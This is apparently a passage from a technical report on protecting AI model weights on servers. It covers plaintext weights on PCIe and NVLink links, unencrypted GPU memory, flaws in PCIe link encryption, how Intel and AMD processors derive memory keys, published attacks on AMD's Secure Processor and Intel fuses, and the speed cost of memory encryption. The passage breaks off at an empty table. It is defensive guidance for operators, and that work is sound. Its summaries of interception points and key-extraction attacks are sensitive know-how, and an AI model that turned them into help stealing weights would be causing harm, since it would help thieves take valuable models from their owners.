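The memory controller decrypts weights for a GPU as it does for any other read, then passes them to the PCIe port, which sends the plaintext to the GPU in packets. The GPU could not use the ciphertext, because decrypting it would require the host address of every line and the memory key, which never leaves the processor.

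PCIe traffic is easier to record than DDR5 traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe PCIe analyzers as common tools for debugging new chips and testing whether products meet the standard. An analyzer sits between the host and the device, records everything that crosses the connector, and converts it into a readable form. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the 2021 Hermes attack, in which researchers extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

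A listener on one of the 16 memory channels of a server with TME gets about 9 GB of this model, in scattered pieces of ciphertext, while a listener on one GPU's PCIe link gets 17.5 GB of plaintext. If an operator instead puts a full copy of the model on every GPU to serve more users, one link carries all 140 GB. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, which is enough for a full copy.

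An intruder who can open a server with plain TME should therefore prefer the PCIe link to the memory bus. GPU cards in ordinary slots are the easiest target, because an analyzer fits between the card and the slot. Larger servers mount GPUs on a shared board without such slots, but the links still reach the host through connectors or cables. An operator who inspects DIMMs for interposers should also inspect the PCIe slots, connectors and cables.

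### Whether GPUs encrypt their memory

For most data center GPUs, the makers' documents list no encryption of HBM:

| GPU | Memory | What the maker documents |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 (Hopper) | HBM | Not encrypted |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | HBM | Encryption of PCIe and NVLink traffic, none listed for HBM |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | DRAM outside the GPU's package | Encrypted in confidential mode |
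| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM | Memory "protected", without a stated method |
| AMD Instinct MI350 series | HBM | Encryption of GPU communication, none listed for HBM |
| AMD Instinct MI400 series | HBM | "Advanced security" |

Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100, a close relative of the B200, does, but could not test this because no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) describes HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell as access-controlled but unencrypted.

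NVIDIA's own documents mostly support *CloakLM*. In the August 2025 release notes, the paragraphs on the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 are nearly identical, except that the second adds that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory. NVIDIA would probably have included this for the B200, its more expensive product, if it applied there. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but in its explanation of the data flow, the GPU decrypts everything on its way into protected memory. Buyers should assume that HBM on a B200 holds plaintext.

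It is harder to tell whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA promises protection for GPU memory in *Confidential AI Solutions*, but access controls alone could provide that. StorageReview reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, encrypts data in transit on every bus. NVIDIA would need to clarify whether that includes the wires between a GPU and its HBM.

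AMD's claims are also about links. AMD (2025) lists trusted firmware, verified hardware and encrypted "high-speed GPU communication" for the MI350 series. AMD (2026) announced the MI400 series with HBM4 and security that it does not specify (see the table).

According to *CloakLM*, GPU memory is left unencrypted because a GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model and encryption would slow each access. This is plausible, but encryption is still possible, since the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its external memory. However, that card moves roughly 1.6 TB per second and a B200 about five times as much, so the B200 would need far more encryption hardware.

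Without encryption, the weights in HBM depend on access control for protection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, note that outside confidential mode, host administrators can read a GPU's memory over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks them. The team tested part of this firewall on an H100 by reading all 16 MB of the GPU's control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. About 99.8% of the roughly four million reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of the registers with nonzero values do, and Gu and colleagues want it to.

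### Probing memory inside the package

NVIDIA left HBM unencrypted on Hopper because it considers memory inside the GPU's package safe from common physical tools such as interposers. TechInsights (2025) examined a B200 board and found eight HBM stacks packaged with the GPU silicon, each with eight memory dies on top of a controller die. This construction supports NVIDIA's view because it has no slot where an attacker could insert a device. HBM of this type has 1,024 data wires per stack, so an attacker trying to read the traffic would have to reach thousands of microscopic wires inside the package without stopping the GPU.

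Gu and colleagues add that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. They exclude such attacks from the threat model, and NVIDIA likewise excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

Stealing the memory is no easier, because HBM is DRAM and loses its contents without power, and a thief can't pull out a cooled stack and plug it into another machine. An attacker has to get the weights from underneath the heat sink of a GPU that is still powered.

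The argument is weaker against a dishonest company that rents out GPUs. It could alter a GPU's package in a laboratory, ruining as many chips as it takes to get one right, then install the working GPU and wait for a customer to load weights onto it. Attestation checks the GPU's built-in key and firmware, and a change to the wiring might affect neither. This would be very expensive, but some models are worth a great deal to a government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing creates, were not built for sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing with them, and expose only a minimal interface.

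Nobody appears to have published a test of probing HBM inside a GPU, or of how long HBM keeps its data without power. The closest experiments concern Rowhammer. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023), Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues flipped bits in an older type of HBM by accessing it repeatedly. The error rate differed by up to 79% between channels of the same chip, and the chip had defenses that its maker had not disclosed. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) reports a more detailed study of HBM2 chips. Both studies concern corrupting data, not reading it. The case for leaving HBM unencrypted therefore rests on engineering judgment. That judgment seems sound against a technician with an hour of access, but it has not been tested against a well-funded laboratory.

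A more ordinary risk is that weights remain in GPU memory after a server restart, because the GPUs may never lose power. In confidential mode, a reset wipes GPU memory and deletes the session keys before the host can read the memory again. On a server without that mode, an operator can test whether data survives by filling a GPU's memory with a known pattern, restarting the server, and searching for the pattern with a program that reads memory before writing to it.

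### Encrypting the link in software

Because the GPU can't read a confidential VM's private memory, NVIDIA's driver uses a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer) in host memory that both the VM and the GPU can access. Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer, so the driver puts only encrypted data there.

The driver and the GPU first agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute the same secret without sending it over the link. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100 by Gu and colleagues' list. For each piece of the shard:

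1. The driver encrypts the weights with AES-GCM and computes an authentication tag.
2. It places the ciphertext and the tag in the staging buffer.
3. The GPU's copy engine, the part that moves data in and out, fetches them over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the weights and writes them to protected HBM.

AES-GCM gives the link protections that TME lacks. The driver encrypts each message with a new initialization vector (IV), an extra number that changes the ciphertext, so the same weights sent twice look unrelated and a dictionary of ciphertexts is useless. The authentication tag exposes any alteration. Replay also fails because the GPU uses its own count of the IV instead of any IV sent with the message, and an old message no longer matches that count.

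Because messages on a link arrive in order, each end needs only one counter per channel and direction to check freshness, while DRAM would need billions.

A channel must never use the same IV twice with one key. NVIDIA warns that transfers fail when the IVs run out. Part of the 96-bit IV is presumably fixed, because a 96-bit counter would last trillions of years at a billion messages per second. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software couldn't replace the keys during operation on Blackwell or on eight-GPU Hopper systems. For the Hopper systems, NVIDIA's remedy is to shut down and relaunch the VM, which creates new keys. Operators who keep a confidential VM running for months may want to check whether their version still has this limit.

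Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in this scheme on an H100 with an AMD host. The driver encrypted the content of its commands to the GPU but left most of their metadata readable. A malicious host might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing that metadata. The duration of some transfers also revealed their size, but none of these weaknesses exposed weights.

However, the weights travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA driver, so the team marked the security of that path as unknown. Asad and Grunseid later supplied some of the missing evidence on a B200. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the host, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB. Weights go in the opposite direction, but the researchers found that those transfers use the same library and have a similar speed limit of about 10 GB/s. At that speed, a shard loads in less than two seconds.

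NVIDIA's stated goals include preventing interposers on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" from leaking data. The staging buffer achieves this for PCIe. NVIDIA cannot guarantee it for DDR, because Intel or AMD provides the encryption there, and TEE.fail got past both. If false attestation deceives the weight owner's software, as in TEE.fail, the software may also send the weights to a system with no encrypted link.

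### Encrypting the link in hardware

PCIe has its own encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). According to SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities*, IDE arrived with version 6.0 of the standard and also uses AES-GCM. With IDE, however, the port on the processor encrypts each packet and the port on the GPU decrypts it, so processor cores no longer spend time on encryption.

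IDE protects only the link. A companion protocol, TDISP, lets a confidential VM verify a device and then give it access to the VM's private memory. Intel implements this as TDX Connect and AMD as SEV-TIO. Once the VM accepts the GPU, the memory controller decrypts the weights with the VM's key, and the PCIe port encrypts them again with the link's key. The weights are plaintext only inside the processor and the GPU, and the transfer no longer needs a staging buffer.

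The processor and the GPU both have to support IDE, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* lists Intel's Xeon 6 processors in the 6700P-B and 6500P-B series and AMD's EPYC 9005 as affected by flaws in IDE, so these evidently support it. NVIDIA promises IDE support for its Blackwell GPUs.

Software support has lagged. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell could still use only staging buffers with NVIDIA's driver 590. They also report that Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's tests, published in June, used the newer driver 595 and also used staging buffers. A buyer who is offered "PCIe encryption" should ask which of the two methods the server uses today.

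IDE would also be useful on a server with plain TME or SME, because it needs only two ports that share a key. It would protect the shard in step 3 of its path without a confidential VM. But the vendors are building their software around confidential VMs, so an operator who doesn't use them may not find a setting to enable IDE.

### The flaws in IDE

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the body that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification itself. The Hacker News (2025) credits four Intel employees with finding them. In each case, a receiver can accept data that is genuine but old or out of place:

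| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | A port misses a check on the order of packets, so an attacker can rearrange traffic and make the receiver use stale data. |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A device gives up waiting for an answer without fully clearing the request. It may later accept the wrong data from a packet with a matching tag. |
| CVE-2025-9614 | A device moves to a new owner without fully flushing its old traffic. Writes from the previous owner's session may take effect in the new one. |

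The flaws don't reveal the link's key or help an attacker who only listens. An attacker could use the first to feed a GPU outdated weights. The third is more worrying for a company that rents out GPUs, because it crosses the boundary between customers. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the first flaw at 1.8 out of 10, while *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists 6.5 for the third under an older scoring system.

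PCI-SIG responded by changing the standard. The change is titled "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (a TLP is a PCIe packet), according to CERT/CC, the US center that coordinated the disclosure. In CERT/CC's note, Sarvepalli (2025) tells manufacturers to follow the updated standard and its first erratum, and users to install firmware updates from their suppliers.

These flaws did not affect weights sent to NVIDIA GPUs through staging buffers, which rely on the driver's encryption rather than IDE. They will matter when operators switch to IDE, so the firmware update should come first.

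### Links between GPUs

When several GPUs answer a request together, each keeps its own part of the weights, and NVLink mostly carries intermediate results. In training, however, a common method divides the weights among the GPUs and has each one collect the missing parts from the others whenever it needs them, so the whole model crosses the links repeatedly. Some loading software also sends the weights to one GPU, which then copies them to the rest.

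On Hopper, an eight-GPU confidential VM uses NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, which encrypts traffic to the host but leaves NVLink in plaintext. *CloakLM* describes NVLink as encrypted on both generations, but NVIDIA's release notes contradict this for Protected PCIe mode. In a thread on its developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, NVIDIA confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise NVLink traffic and called the design an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It also said an attack would be hard because NVLink is proprietary, which makes analyzers difficult to obtain. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, NVIDIA said, and the added device might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

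These points are fair for an outside attacker, but people made similar arguments about DDR5 until Chuang and colleagues built their interposer. The owner of a valuable model who trains it on someone else's Hopper servers is trusting that nobody has built one for NVLink.

Blackwell closes this gap with encryption hardware in the NVLink ports. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists up to eight on B200 and B300 systems, and Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on eight B200s with NVLink encryption on. This encryption applies only in confidential mode, so a server with plain TME shouldn't be assumed to encrypt NVLink, whatever its GPU generation.

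### The processor link in Grace and Vera systems

NVIDIA's Arm processors connect to their GPUs over NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. The link is coherent, meaning the processor and GPU share one consistent view of memory and can work on the same data without first copying it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the link's bandwidth between Vera and Rubin at 1.8 TB/s, seven times that of PCIe 6.0. This is fast enough that software can leave weights in the processor's memory and have the GPU read them repeatedly, which gives an attacker listening on the link more than one chance to record them.

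For Grace, the older processor, the documents give little reason to expect encryption on this link. NVIDIA's white paper requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV for the confidential mode of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which excludes Grace. However, NVIDIA said in a forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, that the lack of a confidential mode was specific to the GB10 and did not extend to all Grace-Blackwell chips, including the GB200. That one-sentence reply is weak evidence on which to base a purchase. Unless NVIDIA confirms in writing that the link is encrypted, the owner of a GB200 should treat NVLink-C2C as plaintext, even if Grace encrypts its own memory. The link has no slot for an analyzer, so an attacker would have to tap it on the board itself.

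VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as encrypting every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the NVLink network that joins them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* attributes this to the Vera processor's confidential computing features, which Grace lacks. The rack entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Independent researchers have not yet published an examination of it like Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, so the evidence that every link is encrypted comes from NVIDIA.

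## Keys held inside the processor

The attacks described so far read data that the processor had already decrypted, or exploited ciphertext without decrypting it. None recovered a memory encryption key, which would let an attacker decrypt a stolen memory module or a recording of the memory bus.

### How Intel and AMD make the key

Intel's processors compute the TME key from two inputs. One is a value that changes at reboot, which Intel's specification calls the ephemeral derivation component. The other is a secret built into the individual chip. If E is the first and S the second, then:

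```
TME key = KDF(E, S)
```

A key-derivation function (KDF) mixes two inputs so that nobody can work out the result without knowing both. A security engine inside the processor does the calculation, and software can't read the result.

AMD's method is simpler. The Secure Processor, a small Arm core on the same chip that runs its own firmware, generates a random SME key at each system reset. According to Kaplan and colleagues, this key does not depend on any permanent secret. Extracting all of an AMD chip's permanent secrets would therefore not help an attacker find its SME key, whereas doing the same on an Intel chip might reveal S.

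Firmware that supports standby may save E in a UEFI variable, which usually sits in a flash chip on the motherboard. The 2026 revision of Intel's specification clarifies that the memory key itself is not stored outside the processor. A thief who copies E still lacks S, which differs from chip to chip, so feeding E to another processor would produce a different key.

The original processor can presumably rebuild the old key from the saved value, E, since that is the reason for saving it. An attacker who had both E and S, and knew the function, could compute the key on any computer. Turning standby off removes the need to save E.

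### Restarts, standby and power loss

| Event | TME key | SME or TSME key |
|---|---|---|
| Start after power was off | New, unless the owner chose to keep it for non-volatile memory | New |
| Restart without loss of power | New or old, depending on the firmware | New |
| Waking from standby | Old key restored, on processors that support this | Old key has to return, or memory would be unreadable |

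The second row needs checking on Intel machines. Intel's specification calls for a new key at every restart, but not all firmware requests one. Prajapati (2023), in *soc/intel/common*, describes the behavior in coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's built-in firmware. TME always makes a new key after a loss of power but reuses the old key on a warm restart unless the firmware's builder selects an option to change it. Kumar (2023), in *soc/intel/meteorlake*, turned that option on for one family of Intel PC chips, after developers withdrew an earlier attempt because of trouble with repeated reboots.

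Keeping the old key across a restart is useful for firmware such as coreboot, which stores some data in a region of DRAM and reads it again after the restart. With a new key, that data would decrypt to garbage. Prajapati's change therefore also lets the builder use TME's exclusion range to leave this region unencrypted.

Most servers run other firmware, so these changes don't show how a given Xeon machine behaves. An operator can check by reading register 982H after an ordinary restart. If bit 2 is 1 (for example, a value of 0x27 rather than 0x23), the processor has restored an old key, and the server is vulnerable to the USB-stick attack described in the section on cold-boot attacks. The pattern test in that section is a more direct check.

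Restoring a key can also fail, in which case the processor leaves encryption off and the last three bits of the register are 100. The script that masks the register with 0x80000003 detects this case.

For non-volatile memory, Intel offers an option to regenerate or reuse the same TME key across power cycles. The owner can then read the data after a power failure, but a thief who takes the whole server and starts it from their own disk might be able to read it too.

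### Keys that software supplies

With TME-MK, software can load its own key into the encryption engine. *Runtime Encryption of Memory With Intel® Total Memory Encryption* (Khosravi, 2022) lists four settings for each KeyID: a software-supplied key, a hardware-generated key, the ordinary TME key, or no encryption. The instruction that loads a key affects only one processor, so software on a two-processor server has to run it on both.

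Nobody can read the key back out of the encryption engine, but the software that supplied it has already handled it in plaintext. A copy passes through the caches and may reach DRAM. If TME bypass is on, that copy could be stored unencrypted in a DIMM, alongside the data the key protects. Software should overwrite its copy as soon as it has loaded the key into the engine.

The owner has to trust the program that generates the key, the place that stores it and the operating system that loads it. A hostile operating system could load a key the attacker already knows, or leave memory unencrypted, and applications would run as before. Intel suggests combining supplied keys with attestation or a key service, which could withhold the key from a machine running the wrong software.

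A long-lived key also prolongs the weaknesses of deterministic encryption. An attacker on the bus can compare recordings from before and after a restart, and old ciphertext still decrypts if it is put back months later. A long-lived key has no benefit for ordinary DRAM, so a hardware-generated key is the better choice.

### Attacks on AMD's Secure Processor

The Secure Processor manages the SME key and signs attestation statements. Researchers have taken it over by exploiting flaws in its firmware and by disturbing its power supply.

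*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack on a Milan-generation EPYC 7413. The researchers ran their own code on the Secure Processor and extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, which an administrator can do remotely on many servers.

The attack combines two flaws. The first is in startup code that AMD can't change after manufacture. In 2021, AMD mitigated it with a firmware update whose version number let customers reject machines running the vulnerable release. The second flaw, in the protection of the chip's fuses, defeats that mitigation. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action because the attack depends on the first flaw. This is a poor reason on Milan, where the first flaw is permanent. The two later generations, Zen 4 and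 Zen 5, have an additional check that blocks the attack's first step.

The first flaw also matters to operators who use only SME or TSME. Someone who handles a Milan server before delivery could plant code in the Secure Processor's firmware, and the server would still start normally. The planted code would run on the core that makes the SME key, though the researchers don't report reading a key this way. AMD recommends rewriting the flash chip with an official firmware image, which is a sensible precaution for any second-hand Milan server.

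Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the Secure Processor by briefly lowering its supply voltage, using about $42 worth of equipment. They succeeded on one processor from each EPYC generation then on sale: the 7281 (Zen 1), the 7272 (Zen 2) and the 72F3 (Zen 3). They extracted attestation keys and, on Zen 3, the seeds from which the chip derives newer attestation keys. They also explain that custom firmware would let an attacker decrypt a confidential VM's memory. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

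This attack requires opening the server and soldering wires to the motherboard, which few thieves would do on site. A machine that an attacker has altered and returned to service is a greater danger, because the attacker's firmware could then control its future keys.

### Fused keys in Intel's low-power chips

Chip makers often store permanent secrets in fuses, tiny conductors that they burn out at the factory to record ones and zeros. Intel encrypts the most sensitive secrets before writing them. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reports recovering the key that decrypts them on two generations of low-power processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. The fuses belong to Intel's management engine, a small separate computer inside the chip, similar in role to AMD's Secure Processor. The researchers used an Intel debug mode and voltage faults.

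Every chip of a generation shares this decryption key, so an attacker has to extract it only once. The fused secrets differ between chips, so the attacker still has to get them from each chip itself.

In a related dispute over SGX, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced in August 2024 that they had extracted an SGX root key. Intel (2024) answered that the key was still encrypted and, even if decrypted, would apply to only one machine. In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the same company announced that they had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) describes this as the key that decrypts a device's SGX key, so the encryption Intel cited in 2024 may no longer protect Gemini Lake chips.

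Intel says the 2026 problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which it sold under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names, and that TDX is unaffected. It adds that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked current fixes and the recommended firmware write protection. In a forum post, Intel says it changed its SGX attestation service to refer to a security advisory for one of the affected chips.

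None of these processors is a Xeon, and nobody has shown that any of the extracted secrets is the S in TME's formula. But the results do show that some of Intel's fused secrets could be extracted.

### Reading the chip itself

A laboratory can read fuses with an electron microscope, because blown fuses look different from intact ones. Positive Technologies notes that this destroys the chip, and that encrypted fuses would yield only ciphertext. *CRESS* (2026), which proposes a scoring system for this kind of attack, rates reading keys from a chip's unprotected permanent storage as medium complexity and cites earlier work that needed only a standard laboratory. It scores a scenario and doesn't report an experiment on a server processor.

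The processor's caches and registers are made of SRAM, a type of memory that loses its contents soon after the power fails. Mahmod and Hicks (2022), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, cite research in which SRAM kept part of its data for a few milliseconds at temperatures below −110 °C. They cooled a Raspberry Pi 4 computer to −40 °C and interrupted its power for a few milliseconds. About half the bits in its cache were wrong afterwards, no better than chance, so nothing useful had survived.

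Their own attack, Volt Boot, doesn't depend on cold. It keeps power flowing to the memory while the rest of the chip restarts. They tested it on three Arm chips:

| Chip | Where the data was | What survived the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom BCM2711 (Raspberry Pi 4) | First-level caches and vector registers | All of the test data |
| Broadcom BCM2837 (Raspberry Pi 3) | First-level caches and vector registers | All of the test data |
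| NXP i.MX535 | General-purpose on-chip memory | A test image, with 2.7% errors |

These results come from simple test programs. When the Raspberry Pi 4 ran Linux and the test data filled the whole cache, 86–92% of the data was recoverable, because other programs had displaced the rest. The second-level caches of both Broadcom chips held no recoverable data, because the graphics processor overwrites them at startup.

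Mahmod and Hicks argue that the method could work on any chip that powers its memory and cores separately, but they did not test it on Intel or AMD server processors. If it did work on one, the caches would be a more promising target than the key registers, since they may hold plaintext recently used by any program. A large server processor has a few hundred megabytes of cache, which is ample room for a disk key but only about 0.3% of a 140 GB model. Clearing the caches in hardware at startup would prevent the attack.

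### No published recovery of a live memory key

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no paper that reports recovering a TME or SME key in use on a running machine. The nearest result was the extraction of the attestation secret from an AMD Milan processor. The search didn't cover earlier papers, conference talks or secret government work, so it is only weak evidence that nobody has recovered such a key.

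| Route | Chips in the closest result | Secret obtained | What separates it from a live TME or SME key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaws | EPYC 7413 | Root secret for attestation | The SME key is random and doesn't depend on this secret |
| Voltage faults | EPYC 7281, 7272 and 72F3 | Attestation keys and seeds | Every attempt begins with a reset, which replaces the SME key |
| Debug access, with voltage faults | Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake | Key that decrypts the fuses | An attacker would still need both S and E |
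| Probing the die | No server processor | Permanently stored keys, in a scenario | A chip without power no longer holds the live key |
| Remanence | BCM2711, BCM2837 and i.MX535 | Test data | A reset replaces the SME key, and ordinary software can't read its registers |

### What a stolen key opens

A live memory key would be useful only to someone who also had ciphertext from the same machine, either from stolen modules or from a device on the bus. The key would decrypt that machine's memory until a reset replaced it. It would still decrypt ciphertext recorded before the reset, even years later.

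An attacker with an attestation key can make their own machine pass as trusted hardware from anywhere, although the key alone does not decrypt memory. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that an attacker can use keys extracted from one processor against a VM on another host without physical access to that host. Chuang and colleagues obtained the equivalent Intel key by monitoring the memory bus.

AMD designed SEV-SNP's attestation keys to limit this damage. Startup code takes the chip's root secret R and hashes it repeatedly, more times for older firmware. Leaving out some details, firmware version v receives:

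```
seed(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to R
```

H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The seed for version 4 is R hashed 251 times, and the seed for version 3 is R hashed 252 times. A thief who steals the version 4 seed can hash it once to get the version 3 seed, but can't reverse the hash to get the version 5 seed. If version 4 has a flaw, AMD can release version 5 and customers can require it.

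An attacker who has R itself can compute the seed for every version, including those AMD hasn't released yet, so no firmware update helps. The researchers extracted R from the EPYC 7413. An attacker could buy one Milan processor, extract its R, and forge statements for as long as customers accept that chip's certificates.

The owner of valuable weights should therefore not rely on attestation from Milan processors without separate proof of who manages the machine.

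## What encryption costs in speed on AI servers

Plain TME and SME slow most programs by 0–5%. A language model running on GPUs should slow down less, because it mostly uses the GPUs' own memory, which TME and SME don't encrypt. Some published slowdowns of up to 40% come from confidential VMs and confidential GPUs, where most of the slowdown has causes other than memory encryption.

### Where the delay comes from

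Encryption adds a slight delay, mainly to reads that miss the processor's caches. The encryption engine can compute the AES-XTS tweak while the DRAM is still responding, but it can't decrypt the data until the ciphertext arrives.

Writes mostly escape the delay, as Intel notes, because a core carries on without waiting for the changed line to leave the cache.

In tests on 3rd-generation Xeon processors with 128-bit keys, Intel found that encryption added up to 11.6 ns to a read that missed the last-level cache, except in one workload whose results were too noisy to interpret. An ordinary DRAM read takes roughly 100 ns, so a program that has to finish each read before starting the next would get up to about 10% fewer reads per second. Few programs do that all the time. One that spent a fifth of its time on such reads would take up to about 2.3% longer.

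Encryption slows programs less when they read memory in order, because the processor fetches the next cache lines early and the encryption engine can work on many lines at once. AES needs 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, compared with 10 for a 128-bit key, so the delay may be slightly longer on processors that use 256-bit keys.

This delay does not slow calculations inside a GPU. Once the model's weights are in the GPU's HBM, the host's encryption engine handles little more than prompts, generated text and commands to the GPU.

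### Tests of plain TME and SME

Cloudflare's 2020 test, run on a 2nd-generation EPYC 7642 with eight DDR4 modules, is now mainly of historical interest. Encryption slowed STREAM, a test of memory bandwidth, by 2.6–4.2%. The average loss over 11 results was only 0.7%. If those 11 include the four from STREAM, the other seven must have averaged about 1% faster with encryption on, which can only be noise. The STREAM result is the better guide for a server that uses its memory heavily.

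The most useful independent data come from Larabel, in *AMD SME Benchmark Genoa*, who ran dozens of programs with SME off and on. The server had two 4th-generation EPYC 9654 processors and about 1.5 TB of memory. These are some of the results:

| Workload | Change in speed with SME on |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database, read-only | +0.7% |
| Matrix multiplication (DGEMM) | −0.1% |
| TensorFlow, AlexNet image model | −0.6% |
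| HPCG, a solver for large systems of equations | −1.4% |
| BERT language model, answering questions | −2.2% |
| ResNet-50 image model | −2.6% |
| Graph500, searching a large network of links | −4.8% |
| ASKAP, processing radio telescope data | −5.8% |

The pattern mostly fits the explanation above. Matrix multiplication reuses data in the caches, while a search through a network jumps from address to address and often can't start one read until it has finished another. OpenFOAM, a fluid simulator, had one of the largest slowdowns, taking 8% longer to build its mesh. Differences of a percent or two may be noise, since one build of the Linux kernel finished 1.6% faster with encryption on. Phoronix also reports no difference in the processors' own power readings.

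Intel tested its own TME-MK with Microsoft's Hyper-V in a configuration based on Azure. It compared encrypted VMs with VMs on the same server with memory encryption off, using workloads that included a web server, the Redis database and BERT. A single VM lost less than 2% of its performance. With 18 VMs running at once, the loss was at most 2.2%, which Intel considers within normal variation. Intel ran each single-VM workload only twice, but its results are in line with Larabel's.

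*Enable security features with no impact to OLTP performance* (2024), by Principled Technologies, reports a Dell-funded test of a server with EPYC 9274F processors. The server processed 0.8% more database orders per minute with SME and SEV-ES, an older form of AMD's encrypted VMs, than without them. This is weak evidence that encryption doesn't slow servers down, because the processors were only about 75% busy and had spare capacity to absorb a small slowdown.

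### Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005

Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of Xeon 6's speed with plain TME on and off, or of EPYC 9005's speed with plain SME on and off. The closest tests are of confidential VMs.

*GCP C3 vs C4 benchmark*, posted on the forum of the blockchain organization Flashbots, compared two rented Google VMs on Xeon 6, one with TDX and one without. Over five runs, the median results differed by no more than 0.4% in every processor and memory test. However, the memory test used random writes, and caches tend to hide the delay of writes. Google may also encrypt the memory of its ordinary VMs, in which case encryption would have slowed both machines equally. In one disk test, the VM without TDX was 14% slower even with the same type of disk, so two rented machines can differ by far more than the effect being measured.

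Phoronix's *Evaluating The Performance Cost To AMD SEV-SNP On EPYC 9005 VMs* (2026) says the overhead typically reported for SEV-SNP is 2–10%. Until someone tests plain memory encryption on EPYC 9005, results from the previous generation are the best available estimate of its overhead.

### Why confidential VMs cost more

Memory encryption is only one of the things that slow down a confidential VM. Intel explains that switching between a TDX VM and the hypervisor takes longer because Intel's software has to save and wipe the processor's registers. Data from disks and network cards needs an extra copy through shared buffers, and encrypting the link between two processors adds delay.

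In Intel's tests on 4th-generation Xeon processors, BERT lost 3.8% of its performance under TDX compared with a VM on a machine with all encryption off. A database that used its disk heavily lost 9.3%. Redis lost between 3.6% and 25%, a range too wide to be explained by reading encrypted DRAM. Its loss depended on the mix of requests and how much spare processor time the VM had.

*Confidential LLM Inference*, by researchers at ETH Zurich with support from Intel, has the most detail on language models that run on the host processor. The team ran Llama 2 on 5th-generation Xeon processors:

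| Setup | Loss of throughput compared with no VM and no protection |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VM, one processor | 1.8–5.4% |
| SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |

The SGX result is probably the closest to plain TME because SGX doesn't need a VM, but it also includes the time spent entering and leaving the protected region.

With two processors, the loss under TDX rose to 12–24%. The researchers blame the encrypted link between the processors and a driver that didn't apply their settings for which processor's memory to use. Splitting each processor's memory into smaller regions, a setting called sub-NUMA clustering, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. Plain TME doesn't affect where memory is placed, so it shouldn't cause losses like these.

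The team also timed each layer of the model and concluded that memory encryption was a major contributor to the slowdown, because the layers that lost the most time move a lot of data. That is plausible, but the slower address translation in a VM also affects those layers. Separating the two effects would require a test that turns encryption on and off and changes nothing else.

### Language models on confidential GPUs

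Confidential mode hardly slows calculations inside the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The losses arise when data or commands pass between the VM and the GPU, and when GPUs exchange data.

Most of the recent measurements come from companies that sell confidential AI services. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai.

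| Study | Hardware | Workload | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
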